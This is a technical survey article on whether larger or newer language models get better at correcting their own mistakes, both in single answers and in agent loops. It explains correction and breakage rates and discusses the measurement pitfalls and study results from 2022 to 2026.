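# How scaling affects language model self-correction and performance in agent loops

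## What self-correction, agent loops and scaling mean

A large language model is a program that learns to continue a piece of writing by training on huge amounts of text. Developers now often run such models as agents, which act on a computer, see what happened and act again until they finish a task. Self-correction means that a model fixes its own mistakes, whether in an answer it has just written or partway through such a run. Researchers disagree about how much this ability improves as models grow, partly because they use both "self-correction" and "scaling" to mean several different things.

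Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The agent runs the test suite, and three tests fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the agent reports the fix. If the agent's edit had left one test failing, it would have read the new error message, revised its edit and run the tests a third time. Only that revision would be self-correction, because the agent would be fixing its own mistake, while the original bug may have been someone else's.

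### The loop and its harness

The cycle in this example is an agent loop, in which a model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result joins the text that the model reads next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. If the model asks to use a tool, for example to run a command, Codex runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If the model replies with an ordinary message, the loop ends. Each new prompt therefore begins with the entire previous one, until the text nears the limit of what the model can read at once and Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

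A language model has no memory of its own between calls, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anything an agent learns from a failed test therefore has to reach the model through the prompt, which also contains the agent's earlier mistakes.

The software around the model is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It runs the loop, supplies the tools, manages memory and may contain rules for retrying failed steps. A test of an agent therefore tests the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. It is unsettled how much of an agent's ability to finish long tasks comes from each. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, lists this among the field's main open measurement problems.

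### Kinds of correction

A failed test is external feedback, meaning information about an attempt that the model did not produce itself. A model that revises its answer without external feedback is attempting intrinsic self-correction, a term from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The procedure in that paper uses three prompts, which ask the model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again in light of the review. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a literature survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found that many papers use "self-correction" for revision both with and without external feedback, but results from one do not carry over to the other.

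External feedback, such as a test result, can show that a program is wrong, but the model still has to find the cause and fix it. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) splits this process into stages. A model writes the program, a computer runs it against tests, a model explains in words why it failed, and a model writes a new version. The explanation is a separate stage because error messages usually give little hint of the cause.

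Errors in longer runs are often less clear-cut than a failed test. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, call it self-recovery when an agent resolves an error through its own later reasoning and actions, without outside help. A hint from a person or a monitoring program counts as outside help, but an error message from a website does not. In one of their examples, an agent filling in a flight search selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" into it. It noticed the problem one step later and reopened the airline's page three steps after that.

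An agent can recover without noticing that anything is wrong. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that switches back and forth between two product pages, learning nothing new, and then picks the product that meets the requirements. Their definition of self-recovery also includes any retry and reflection routines built into the agent, so self-recovery is a property of the model and harness together.

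An agent can also get past an error by resampling, which means making a new, independent attempt instead of revising the last one. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a new attempt can succeed without the model learning anything from the old one. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 30 percent, three attempts raise the chance to about 66 percent, but the agent needs a way to identify the successful attempt, such as a test suite. Olausson and colleagues therefore count repair as beneficial only when it outperforms the same number of new attempts.

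Three rates describe a single round of revision. First-attempt accuracy is the share of tasks the model solves before any correction. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that the revision makes right, and the breakage rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

### Four things called scaling

In the simplest sense, scaling means giving a model more parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size.

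Scaling can also mean increasing pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model to predict text. This compute grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text, so a developer can increase it by training a model of the same size on more text.

After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be as simple as a test suite. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to a model's pass rate as the computation spent on this stage grows. The curve is defined by its ceiling, steepness and midpoint, and curves fitted to the early part of training closely matched later results. This kind of scaling matters for agents because the scored attempt can be a whole run of an agent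 loop, so a reward for finishing the task also rewards getting past the mistakes made on the way.

Lastly, a model can use more computation while answering. Models trained to reason do this by thinking, which here means writing text for themselves before they answer or act. Claude Code has an "effort" setting that controls how deeply the model reasons; deeper reasoning is slower and costs more. Revising an answer is another way to use more computation, and *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classes it as one. A round of self-correction is therefore a small form of scaling, and a gain from it may come more from the extra computation than from the correcting.

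Model generations are successive releases in a model family. A new generation usually changes size, training data and reinforcement learning at once, and often the amount of thinking too. If it corrects itself better than its predecessor, we can't tell from that comparison alone which change was responsible.

Comparing model sizes within one family comes closer to isolating the effect of parameter count. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) did this for mathematical reasoning, with models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more efficiently, but at equal compute the 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one because a smaller model completes more training steps with the same compute.

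Even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of model size, because a larger model trained on the same text uses more pretraining compute, and the stages of training affect one another. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the amount of pretraining data largely determined how fast reinforcement learning raised performance, while model size had a weaker positive effect.

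### Should better models be better critics?

One might expect language models to be able to correct their own errors, because recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it. This is clearly true for some problems. Finding values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions can be hard, but a critic can show that a proposed solution fails by pointing to just one condition it breaks.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used that problem among others but mainly studied text summarization. They trained OpenAI models on human examples of summaries, critiques and revisions. Larger models were generally better at criticizing their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were less obvious. Larger models also improved their summaries by revising them, while small ones did not.

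This supports the expectation, with two qualifications. The models were trained specifically in criticism. Also, the five pretrained models differed in training data as well as size, so the researchers ranked them by how well they predicted the human examples rather than by parameter count.

Two methods from 2023 applied the idea to models without such training, and much of the later interest in self-correction goes back to them. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes an answer, writes feedback on it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gained about 20 percentage points on average. The gains were large where quality is a matter of preference. Evaluators' preference for GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6 percent, while its score on school mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. In 94 percent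 of the mathematics cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has a model retry the whole task after a failure. Before each retry, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which is added to the prompt. For programming tasks, the model also writes its own tests, which a computer then runs. With this method, GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, rose from 80 to 91 percent. Its score on MBPP, a similar set, fell from 80 to 77 percent, probably because of bad tests. About 16 percent of the MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval.

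Both methods failed with the weaker models the researchers tried. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, could not reliably write feedback in the right format, and it often repeated its old answer even when the researchers supplied the feedback. StarChat-beta scored 26 percent on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues concluded that the ability to specify corrections emerges in stronger, larger models.

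In their other results, the gain from self-correction seems to appear at a threshold rather than grow steadily with stronger models. On 100 questions that required looking things up in Wikipedia, Reflexion raised the older text-davinci-003 from 30 to 55 percent, but GPT-4 only from 39 to 51. These experiments are also weak evidence about the effect of size itself. Madaan and colleagues attributed Vicuna's failure to its training on conversations, and they acknowledged that OpenAI had not fully described the sizes or training of its models.

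The opposite expectation is that better models would make fewer errors without getting better at catching the ones that remain. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer did not give the right one to begin with. The same parameters produce the answer and the criticism. They argued that a well-trained model with a good prompt should already give its best response the first time, and that a request to check adds no information and may even pull the model away from a right answer.

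This argument is strongest for intrinsic self-correction, which is where later experiments test it. It is weaker where an error came from random sampling, or where checking is easier than solving. It is weakest in an agent loop, because a failed test gives the model information it did not have when it wrote the program. A better model could well make more use of that information, but it would also be more likely to succeed with a fresh attempt. Olausson and colleagues found that success at writing programs and success at repairing them tend to rise together.

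Duan and colleagues examined runs by two generations of Anthropic's Sonnet models on a common pool of browser and desktop tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 588 errors in 304 runs, or about 1.9 per run, and recovered from 46 percent of them. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 343 errors in 339 runs, or about 1.0 per run, and recovered from 66 percent. Unresolved errors fell from about 1.05 per run to 0.35.

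When a newer model does better in an agent loop, it may be making fewer errors, recovering from more of them, or both. Which of these is happening matters for forecasting how quickly agents will take on longer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to have improved in both respects, but the two recovery percentages describe different sets of mistakes. Its percentage could have risen just because it stopped making the kinds of error that are hard to undo, without any gain in its ability to recover.

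## How to tell a better corrector from a better first attempt

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and then revises every answer once. Call its first-attempt accuracy *A*, its correction rate *c* and its breakage rate *b*. It keeps a share 1 − *b* of the answers it had right and repairs a share *c* of those it had wrong, so its accuracy after the revision is

*A*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *A*)*c*.

The change in accuracy is therefore (1 − *A*)*c* − *Ab*. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this is bookkeeping, not a theory. It holds exactly for any set of tasks, as long as the same rule decides what counts as right before and after the revision. Revision helps when the repairs outnumber the breakages, which happens when

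*c*/*b* > *A*/(1 − *A*).

The right-hand side is the odds that the first attempt is correct. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use this condition as a stability threshold, meaning a system should keep revising only while it holds. Four of the seven models they tested lost accuracy when revising.

Suppose two imaginary models each answer 1,000 questions and then try to correct their answers. Model X gets 600 right at first. It corrects 30 percent of its 400 wrong answers, which adds 120, and changes 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, which removes 30. Its accuracy rises from 60 to 69 percent. Model Y gets 900 right at first. It corrects 40 percent of its 100 wrong answers, which adds 40, and changes 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, which removes 45. Its accuracy falls from 90 to 89.5 percent.

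Model Y is nevertheless the better corrector. It has a higher correction rate than Model X and the same breakage rate, and it would have reached 73 percent accuracy if it had started from Model X's initial accuracy. But when initial accuracy is 90 percent, as Model Y's is, self-correction raises accuracy only if the correction rate is more than 9 times the breakage rate, and Model Y's is only 8 times. At Model X's lower initial accuracy the threshold is 1.5 times, and its correction rate is 6 times its breakage rate.

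The required ratio rises steeply with model accuracy. Reitich gives it as 3 at 75 percent accuracy and 19 at 95 percent. At 95 percent, a model that changes more than about 5.3 percent of its right answers to wrong ones will lose accuracy even if it corrects every wrong answer.

The same thing happens with real models. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models whose parameters anyone can download. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 percentage points from revising and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5. Yet the DeepSeek model corrected a larger share of its wrong answers (48.1 percent, against 35.0 for Llama) and broke a smaller share of its right ones (4.2 percent, against 19.1). Llama gained more because its first-attempt accuracy was only 17.4 percent, which left it 1,089 wrong answers to correct, against 270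 for the DeepSeek model.

To work out how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones, researchers need a record of which answers changed, because accuracy before and after revision shows only the net change. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 when it revised without outside feedback. Reitich shows that GPT-4 may have corrected none of its nine errors and broken eight right answers, or corrected all nine and broken 17, so its correction rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

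### What happens over many rounds

If *c* and *b* stay the same in every round, accuracy after round *t* depends only on accuracy after the round before:

*A*ₜ = *c* + (1 − *b* − *c*)*A*ₜ₋₁.

Accuracy stops changing at *c*/(*c* + *b*), where repairs and breakages balance. This limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by 1 − *b* − *c*. Model X's accuracy rises toward 85.7 percent, reaching 74.9 percent after two rounds, while Model Y's falls toward 88.9 percent. Revision helps when a model's current accuracy is below its limit, which is equivalent to the threshold for a single round.

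Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, write this result as

*A*ₜ = *Upp* − α^*t*(*Upp* − *A*₀),

where *A*₀ is first-attempt accuracy, *Upp* is the limit *c*/(*c* + *b*) and α is 1 − *b* − *c*. They express it through a "confidence level", which is 1 − *b*, and a "critique score", which is *c*. *Upp* is short for upper bound, but for a model that starts above it, as Model Y does, it is a lower bound.

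The same team had already measured both rates for 11 models in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). To revise, each model answered the question again with its earlier answer in view. The table shows three of the paper's GSM8K results beside those of the imaginary models. All figures are percentages, and the limits follow from the formula.

| Model | First attempt | Correction rate | Breakage rate | After one round | Limit |
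|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 69.0 | 85.7 |
| Model Y | 90.0 | 40.0 | 5.0 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 78.1 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7 | 48.1 | 2.7 | 92.7 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 92.1 | 88.2 |

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from one round of revision and compared the predicted curve with five actual rounds. They ran only some of the 64 combinations of eight models and eight sets of tasks. In their plots, the predicted and actual curves lie close together, and accuracy approaches the limit without crossing it, but they give no numerical measure of the error. They also artificially set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values from 0 to 100 percent, and its accuracy always converged to the same level.

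The experimental setup made constant rates more likely because the model saw only its latest answer in each round. An agent usually reads its earlier attempts as well, and its rates may drift as those attempts accumulate.

The rates can also change because the model fixes the easy errors first. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are slips, which it repairs 60 percent of the time, and half are misunderstandings, which it never repairs. Its correction rate is 30 percent in the first round but only 17 percent in the second, because most of the remaining errors are misunderstandings. Something like this may have happened in Li (2026), *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, where DeepSeek-Chat corrected 6 of its 30 errors in the first round of reflection and made no further progress in the next two. At a constant rate, it would have corrected about 15 over all three rounds.

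Reitich tested whether measured rates carry over to other tasks. Small open models solved arithmetic problems, then solved them again with another model's worked solution in the prompt. Rates averaged over a mix of difficulty levels predicted accuracy on new problems with the same mix with an average error of 0.8 points. The average error was 7.1 points when the new problems were all of one difficulty. Reitich also chained two different steps. One model solved a problem using another's solution, then a third model checked and fixed the answer. Multiplying out the average rates for the two steps overestimated the final accuracy on one type of problem by 12 points.

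Even on a fixed task, the rates depend on both the model and the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. A prompt that told the model to look for errors raised its correction rate from 29.8 to 62.3 percent, but also raised its breakage rate from 14.0 to 45.4 percent. Together, these changes lower the limit from 68 to 58 percent. If researchers count only the corrections, a prompt that makes a model more likely to change its answers can easily appear to improve error correction.

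### Four traps

Researchers often report the gain from revision in percentage points. The gain shrinks as accuracy nears 100 percent, because fewer errors remain to be fixed. On GSM8K, Llama 3 70B had better rates than Llama 3 8B in both respects, yet it gained 2.0 points while the smaller model gained 7.1. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found smaller gains for Gemini Pro than for weaker models on two hard benchmarks, and suggests that revision has diminishing returns for stronger models. Revision may be less useful for stronger models, but a model that corrects errors just as well as its predecessor would also gain less if its first attempts were better.

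Rescaling the gain does not fully solve this. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a proposal for evaluating general AI, divides the fall in the error rate by the initial error rate, and warns that models with few initial errors reveal little about learning from feedback. By this measure, Llama 3 8B removed 24 percent of its errors and Llama 3 70B removed 22 percent, so the smaller model still scores higher. Yang and colleagues propose a score that places the final accuracy on a scale from *A*² to 2*A* − *A*², with 0.5 meaning no change. The smaller model scores about 0.67 and the larger about 0.62. Both measures still mix the two rates with the starting accuracy, so reporting the rates themselves is better.

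The correction rate can understate a stronger model's ability to correct errors, because the errors it still makes may be harder. Suppose a weaker model makes 20 slips and 20 misunderstandings, and repairs 12 of the slips and 2 of the misunderstandings. A stronger model makes 4 slips and 16 misunderstandings, and repairs 3 of the slips and 2 of the misunderstandings. The stronger model repairs a larger share of each kind of error, but its overall correction rate is 25 percent, compared with 35 percent for the weaker model.

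Li proposes that stronger models make fewer errors but that the ones they make are harder to correct, and calls this the "error depth hypothesis". Of 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-Chat solved 94.0 percent and corrected 16.7 percent of its errors without hints, while GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 66.4 percent and corrected 26.8 percent of its errors. Calculation mistakes made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 percent of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's errors came mostly from faulty logic or misreading the problem.

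The idea is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected 5, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its correction rate is 6 to 35 percent, which contains GPT-3.5's interval of 20 to 34 percent. The models also classified their own errors, and they may be bad at this. Zhang's two models show the opposite pattern: the more accurate one corrected a larger share of its errors.

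Using an answer key can inflate results much more than either of these. In some experiments, researchers check each answer against the key and ask the model to revise only the wrong ones. The model then can't change a right answer to a wrong one, so *b* is zero and accuracy after *t* rounds is 1 − (1 − *c*)^*t*(1 − *A*₀). With enough rounds, this approaches 100 percent for any correction rate above zero. On four-option questions, a model that starts at 60 percent and replaces each wrong answer with a random guess would reach about 90 percent after five rounds.

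In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's score rose from 191 to 195 with an answer key, instead of falling to 183. The key guarantees that no right answers are broken, so the model must have corrected four wrong ones. This result may be informative about the correction rate, but nobody could get that accuracy in practice without already knowing the answers. By contrast, an agent can run a user's existing test suite during the task, though the suite protects right answers only as well as its tests distinguish right programs from wrong ones.

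Scoring can also make a revision look like a correction when the model has only restated the same answer in a form the scoring program can read. A benchmark usually counts an answer as wrong if the program can't find it in the model's text, for example because the model ran out of space before finishing. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated changes in readability from changes between readable answers in models from 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. Where unreadable answers were fairly common, changes in readability had the larger effect on accuracy. In a smaller check on two much larger models, revision raised accuracy by as much as 27.5 points without any net gain from changes between readable answers.

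This may help explain the 25.5-point gain of Llama-3.1-8B. Its first-attempt accuracy was only 17.4 percent, while Yang and colleagues measured 71.0 percent for the older Llama 3 8B on the same benchmark. The scoring program may have marked some of the newer model's correct answers wrong because it couldn't parse them.

### Three ways to compare models

In the simplest design, each model revises its own answers. This measures what a user would get from adding a round of revision, and it uses errors the models actually made. But each model has a different set of errors to correct, so the design can't separate skill at correcting from the difficulty of the remaining errors. The best models also make few errors to study. A model with 94 percent accuracy has to attempt about 5,000 tasks to produce 300 errors.

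Yang and colleagues used this design on small and large models from three families, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek. On GSM8K, the larger model had the lower breakage rate in all three families. The correction rate rose slightly with size for Llama but fell from 14.5 to 7.5 percent for Qwen and from 5.6 to 3.7 percent for DeepSeek. On BoolQ, where the larger models still made many errors, the correction rate rose sharply with size in all three families. The lower correction rates on GSM8K could mean either that larger models are worse at correcting mathematics or that the few mathematical errors they still make are harder to correct.

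In a second design, researchers ask every model to repair the same flawed solutions, either written by hand or taken from one model. Differences in the correction rate then can't come from differences in the errors, so this is the most direct test of whether correction improves with scale. To also measure how often models break correct solutions, researchers have to include some among the flawed ones.

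Planted errors are a limited test of self-correction because they are not the model's own. A large model may easily repair a slip it would never have made, and still miss the errors it does make. Who seems to have written the text also matters. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), presenting a claim from a model's own reasoning as someone else's work improved correction more than telling the model to distrust itself. The experiments used only 30 tasks per setting, all chosen because the model had failed to identify the error when simply asked to check. The improvement was largest for models that were not already good at finding such errors. If this pattern holds more widely, planted errors would overstate self-correction by different amounts for different models, which could distort a comparison across sizes.

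In the third design, every model attempts the same tasks, and the researchers compare correction rates only on those that all the models got wrong. Each model therefore corrects its own errors, and the tasks are equally hard for all of them. The errors may still differ, since one model may have misread a problem that another merely miscalculated. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) summarizes a comparison of more than 350 models, which suggests that models often make the same errors. When two models both erred on one multiple-choice leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. This design is limited to the small, hard subset of tasks that even the strongest model got wrong, so it can miss improvements in correcting ordinary mistakes.

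Whether models work on shared tasks or revise their own answers, a strong model may by chance fail a task it would normally solve. Researchers can check for this by having each model attempt the tasks it failed again from scratch. If a larger model's correction rate rises only as much as its success rate on these fresh attempts, it has become better at solving the tasks, but the experiment provides no evidence that it has become better at using its earlier answer.

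## Correction without outside feedback

If larger models are better at finding and fixing their own mistakes, the difference should appear in intrinsic self-correction, where they revise their answers without outside help. In early experiments, such revision usually lowered accuracy. Newer models often lose less accuracy when they revise, and they make gains on problems whose answers are easy to check. But there is little good evidence that the ability to self-correct grows with size itself.

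### The early negative results

Huang and colleagues chose three benchmarks on which earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. The earlier researchers had used an answer key to determine when the model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues removed the key, so each model had to keep or change its answer without it. They tested GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 questions in GSM8K and on 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. To save money, they tested three other models on random samples of 200 questions from each. All figures in the table are percentages of correct answers.

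| Model | GSM8K, first attempt | After one round | After two | CommonSenseQA, first attempt | After one round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

Every model did worse after revising than on its first attempt. The two GPT-4 models lost only a few points and were more likely to keep their first answers. GPT-3.5 changed many of its answers on CommonSenseQA. The wrong options there often seem somewhat relevant, so asking a model to look for problems can push it toward one of them. With an answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions had risen from 75.8 to 89.7 percent.

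The smaller losses are uncertain because the samples were small. GPT-4's 4-point first-round loss on GSM8K is a net loss of eight answers, which could be chance if the model changed many answers from right to wrong and many from wrong to right. GPT-3.5's first-round loss on CommonSenseQA is about 460 of 1,221 answers, far too many to be chance. The third benchmark, HotpotQA, had only 100 questions, so Huang and colleagues left it out of their analysis of changed answers.

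Huang and colleagues also traced some earlier gains to a weak first prompt. In a constrained-writing task from the Self-Refine paper, revision had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the revision instructions contained more information about the task than the original instructions did. When they put that information in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any revision, and the old revision procedure lowered its score to 75.1.

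Two rounds of this procedure take five calls to the model, which could instead be used to generate five independent answers and choose the most common one. In a separate experiment with an earlier version of GPT-3.5, choosing the most common of three independent answers raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7 to 82.5 percent, and using nine answers raised it to 88.2 percent.

In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues applied a similar standard to the wider literature, counting a test as fair only if the first answer is the best the model can give with the information available to it during revision. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone makes self-correction work in general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those where a model can split its answer into parts and check each one separately. They concluded that feedback is the bottleneck,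 because models can usually improve an answer when given reliable criticism but struggle to produce that criticism themselves.

### How much depends on the wording

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argued that Huang and colleagues had prompted the models to change their answers. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that you can find a snake in tall grass in a field. When then told to find problems with this answer, it replies that snakes also live in forests and changes its answer to "tropical forest". When told to verify the answer instead, it keeps "field".

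One study compared three wordings of the revision prompt on six benchmarks, with temperature set to zero. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 89.1 percent accuracy before revision. Its accuracy fell to 80.5 percent when the prompt asked it to find problems and to 86.7 percent when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, but rose to 89.7 percent with a neutral request to verify the answer. Llama 3.1 8B went from 73.8 percent to 62.1, 71.8 and 74.8 percent with the same prompts, in that order.

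Wording therefore explains much of the harm in the earlier results, but neutral wording improved the four models' scores by only 0.6 to 1.1 points. The researchers compared the three prompts on the same benchmarks they used to report these gains, so some of the improvement may come from picking the best prompt.

The effect of wording also complicates comparisons between models. Asking the models to find problems lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 8.6 points on average but raised that of the much weaker Mistral 7B by 0.8. If researchers use a single leading prompt for every model, they may be measuring how readily each one changes its answers when the prompt suggests they are wrong. A model could then look like a poor self-corrector because it follows instructions well.

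### Newer models

In April 2026, Liu and Meng published results for seven models on GSM8K, the harder competition problems in MATH, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of reasoning. Revision raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6, and left o4-mini's unchanged. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy.

The breakage rate separated the two groups. Models that avoided a loss changed fewer than 0.5 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. Such a low rate matters because of the revision threshold. At 95 percent accuracy, a model with a breakage rate of 0.5 percent must correct 9.5 percent of its errors to break even, while one with a rate of 2 percent must correct 38 percent.

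Liu and Meng then tried a prompt that told the model to verify its answer first. GPT-4o-mini's breakage rate fell from 2 percent to zero, and its loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2 percent breakage rate can't cause a 6.2-point loss in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several. The prompt made almost no difference to models that already broke very few answers. Liu and Meng infer that prompting can prevent damage, but that correcting more errors probably requires training.

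These results don't follow the age or apparent size of the models. o3-mini is older than GPT-5 and was one of OpenAI's smaller models, yet it gained the most. Claude Opus 4.6's gain of 0.6 points is small enough to need caution, since it would be three answers out of 500.

Models that judge their own answers fairly well can still make them worse by revising. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), most models were correct 60 to 80 percent of the time when judging whether their answers were right. Over repeated rounds, they flagged more of their wrong answers but also failed to recognize many right ones, and revision turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

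Self-correction works better on problems whose answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models on satisfiability (SAT) problems, the long lists of logical conditions that Saunders and colleagues had used, and on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives percentage correction and breakage rates, calculated from the study's counts of changed answers. The BBEH rates cover only questions without answer options.

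| Model | SAT, first attempt | Correction rate | Breakage rate | BBEH, first attempt | Correction rate | Breakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 49.7 | 6.1 | 17.0 | 15.3 | 24.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 73.7 | 0.0 | 28.8 | 13.9 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 68.1 | 0.5 | 35.3 | 21.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 57.5 | 0.7 | 38.2 | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 80.9 | 9.4 | 0.5 |

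On the SAT problems, models with better first attempts generally corrected a larger share of their errors, although Gemini 3 Pro had only seven errors to correct. On BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro had by far the best first attempts but the lowest correction rate. Li calls this pattern the accuracy-correction paradox, but the low correction rate may only mean that the model's remaining errors were harder. Gemini 3 Pro also had by far the lowest breakage rate.

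Across the 23 BBEH tasks, revision tended to help more where two other language models rated the answers easier to verify. It raised scores by an average of 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and lowered them by 4.3 points on movie recommendations. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7 percent of its clues when asked to reconsider them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

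Some of the BBEH gains may come from the prompts. The first prompt asked for an exact short string or number without asking for reasoning. The later prompts asked for a critique, and then for reasoning followed by an answer. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues saw a similar effect with GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA. When only the revision prompt asked for reasoning, accuracy rose from 75.4 to 75.9 percent after revision. Asking for reasoning in the first prompt gave 75.9 percent without any revision.

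In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested later models on harder problems. They gave 170 competition problems to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 35B and GPT-5.6 Luna, with thinking turned off. Up to three rounds of Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 42.2 to 50.3 percent, and all four models improved, by 4.1 to 12.4 points. Overall, the models corrected 17.3 percent of their wrong answers and changed 4.5 percent of their right answers to wrong ones.

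Much of this apparent reversal of the 2023 results could come from differences in starting accuracy. With these two rates, revision raises accuracy for models that start below about 79 percent and lowers it for those that start above. A model starting at 95.5 percent, as GPT-4 did on GSM8K, would lose about 3.5 points, close to the 4 points GPT-4 lost in its first round. The rates would not stay exactly the same on easier problems, but a model can appear to have learned to correct itself just because researchers have moved to harder questions.

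The procedure also affected the results. A simpler method than Self-Refine, in which the models reflected and rewrote in a single step, gained only 3.7 points on average and slightly lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro. With Self-Refine, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used about 36,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 6,500 for the first answers.

Zou and colleagues included a vote among three separate attempts, which scored 39.6 percent on average, lower than the first answers. But they set randomness to zero, which tends to make repeated attempts alike, so this is a weak test of resampling. Thinking was also turned off, so revision may have partly replaced the thinking these models would otherwise do before their first answer.

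### Comparing sizes within a family

None of these comparisons isolates size, because the models also differ in training. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues came closer by testing Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on two sets of math problems and a set of logic and physics questions. With the neutral wording, average accuracy rose by 0.6 points for the smallest model, 4.3 for the middle one and 11.7 for the largest. They suggest that larger models may be better at self-correction, but call their evidence "still very limited".

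The evidence that self-correction improves with scale is weaker than the three gains make it seem, because the largest model had the worst first attempts. It averaged 73.7 percent before revision, compared with 80.6 percent for the smallest model and 81.6 percent for the middle one. On GSM8K, it started almost 11 points below a model with about a fifth as many parameters. After revision, the largest model averaged 85.4 percent, slightly less than the middle model's 85.9 percent.

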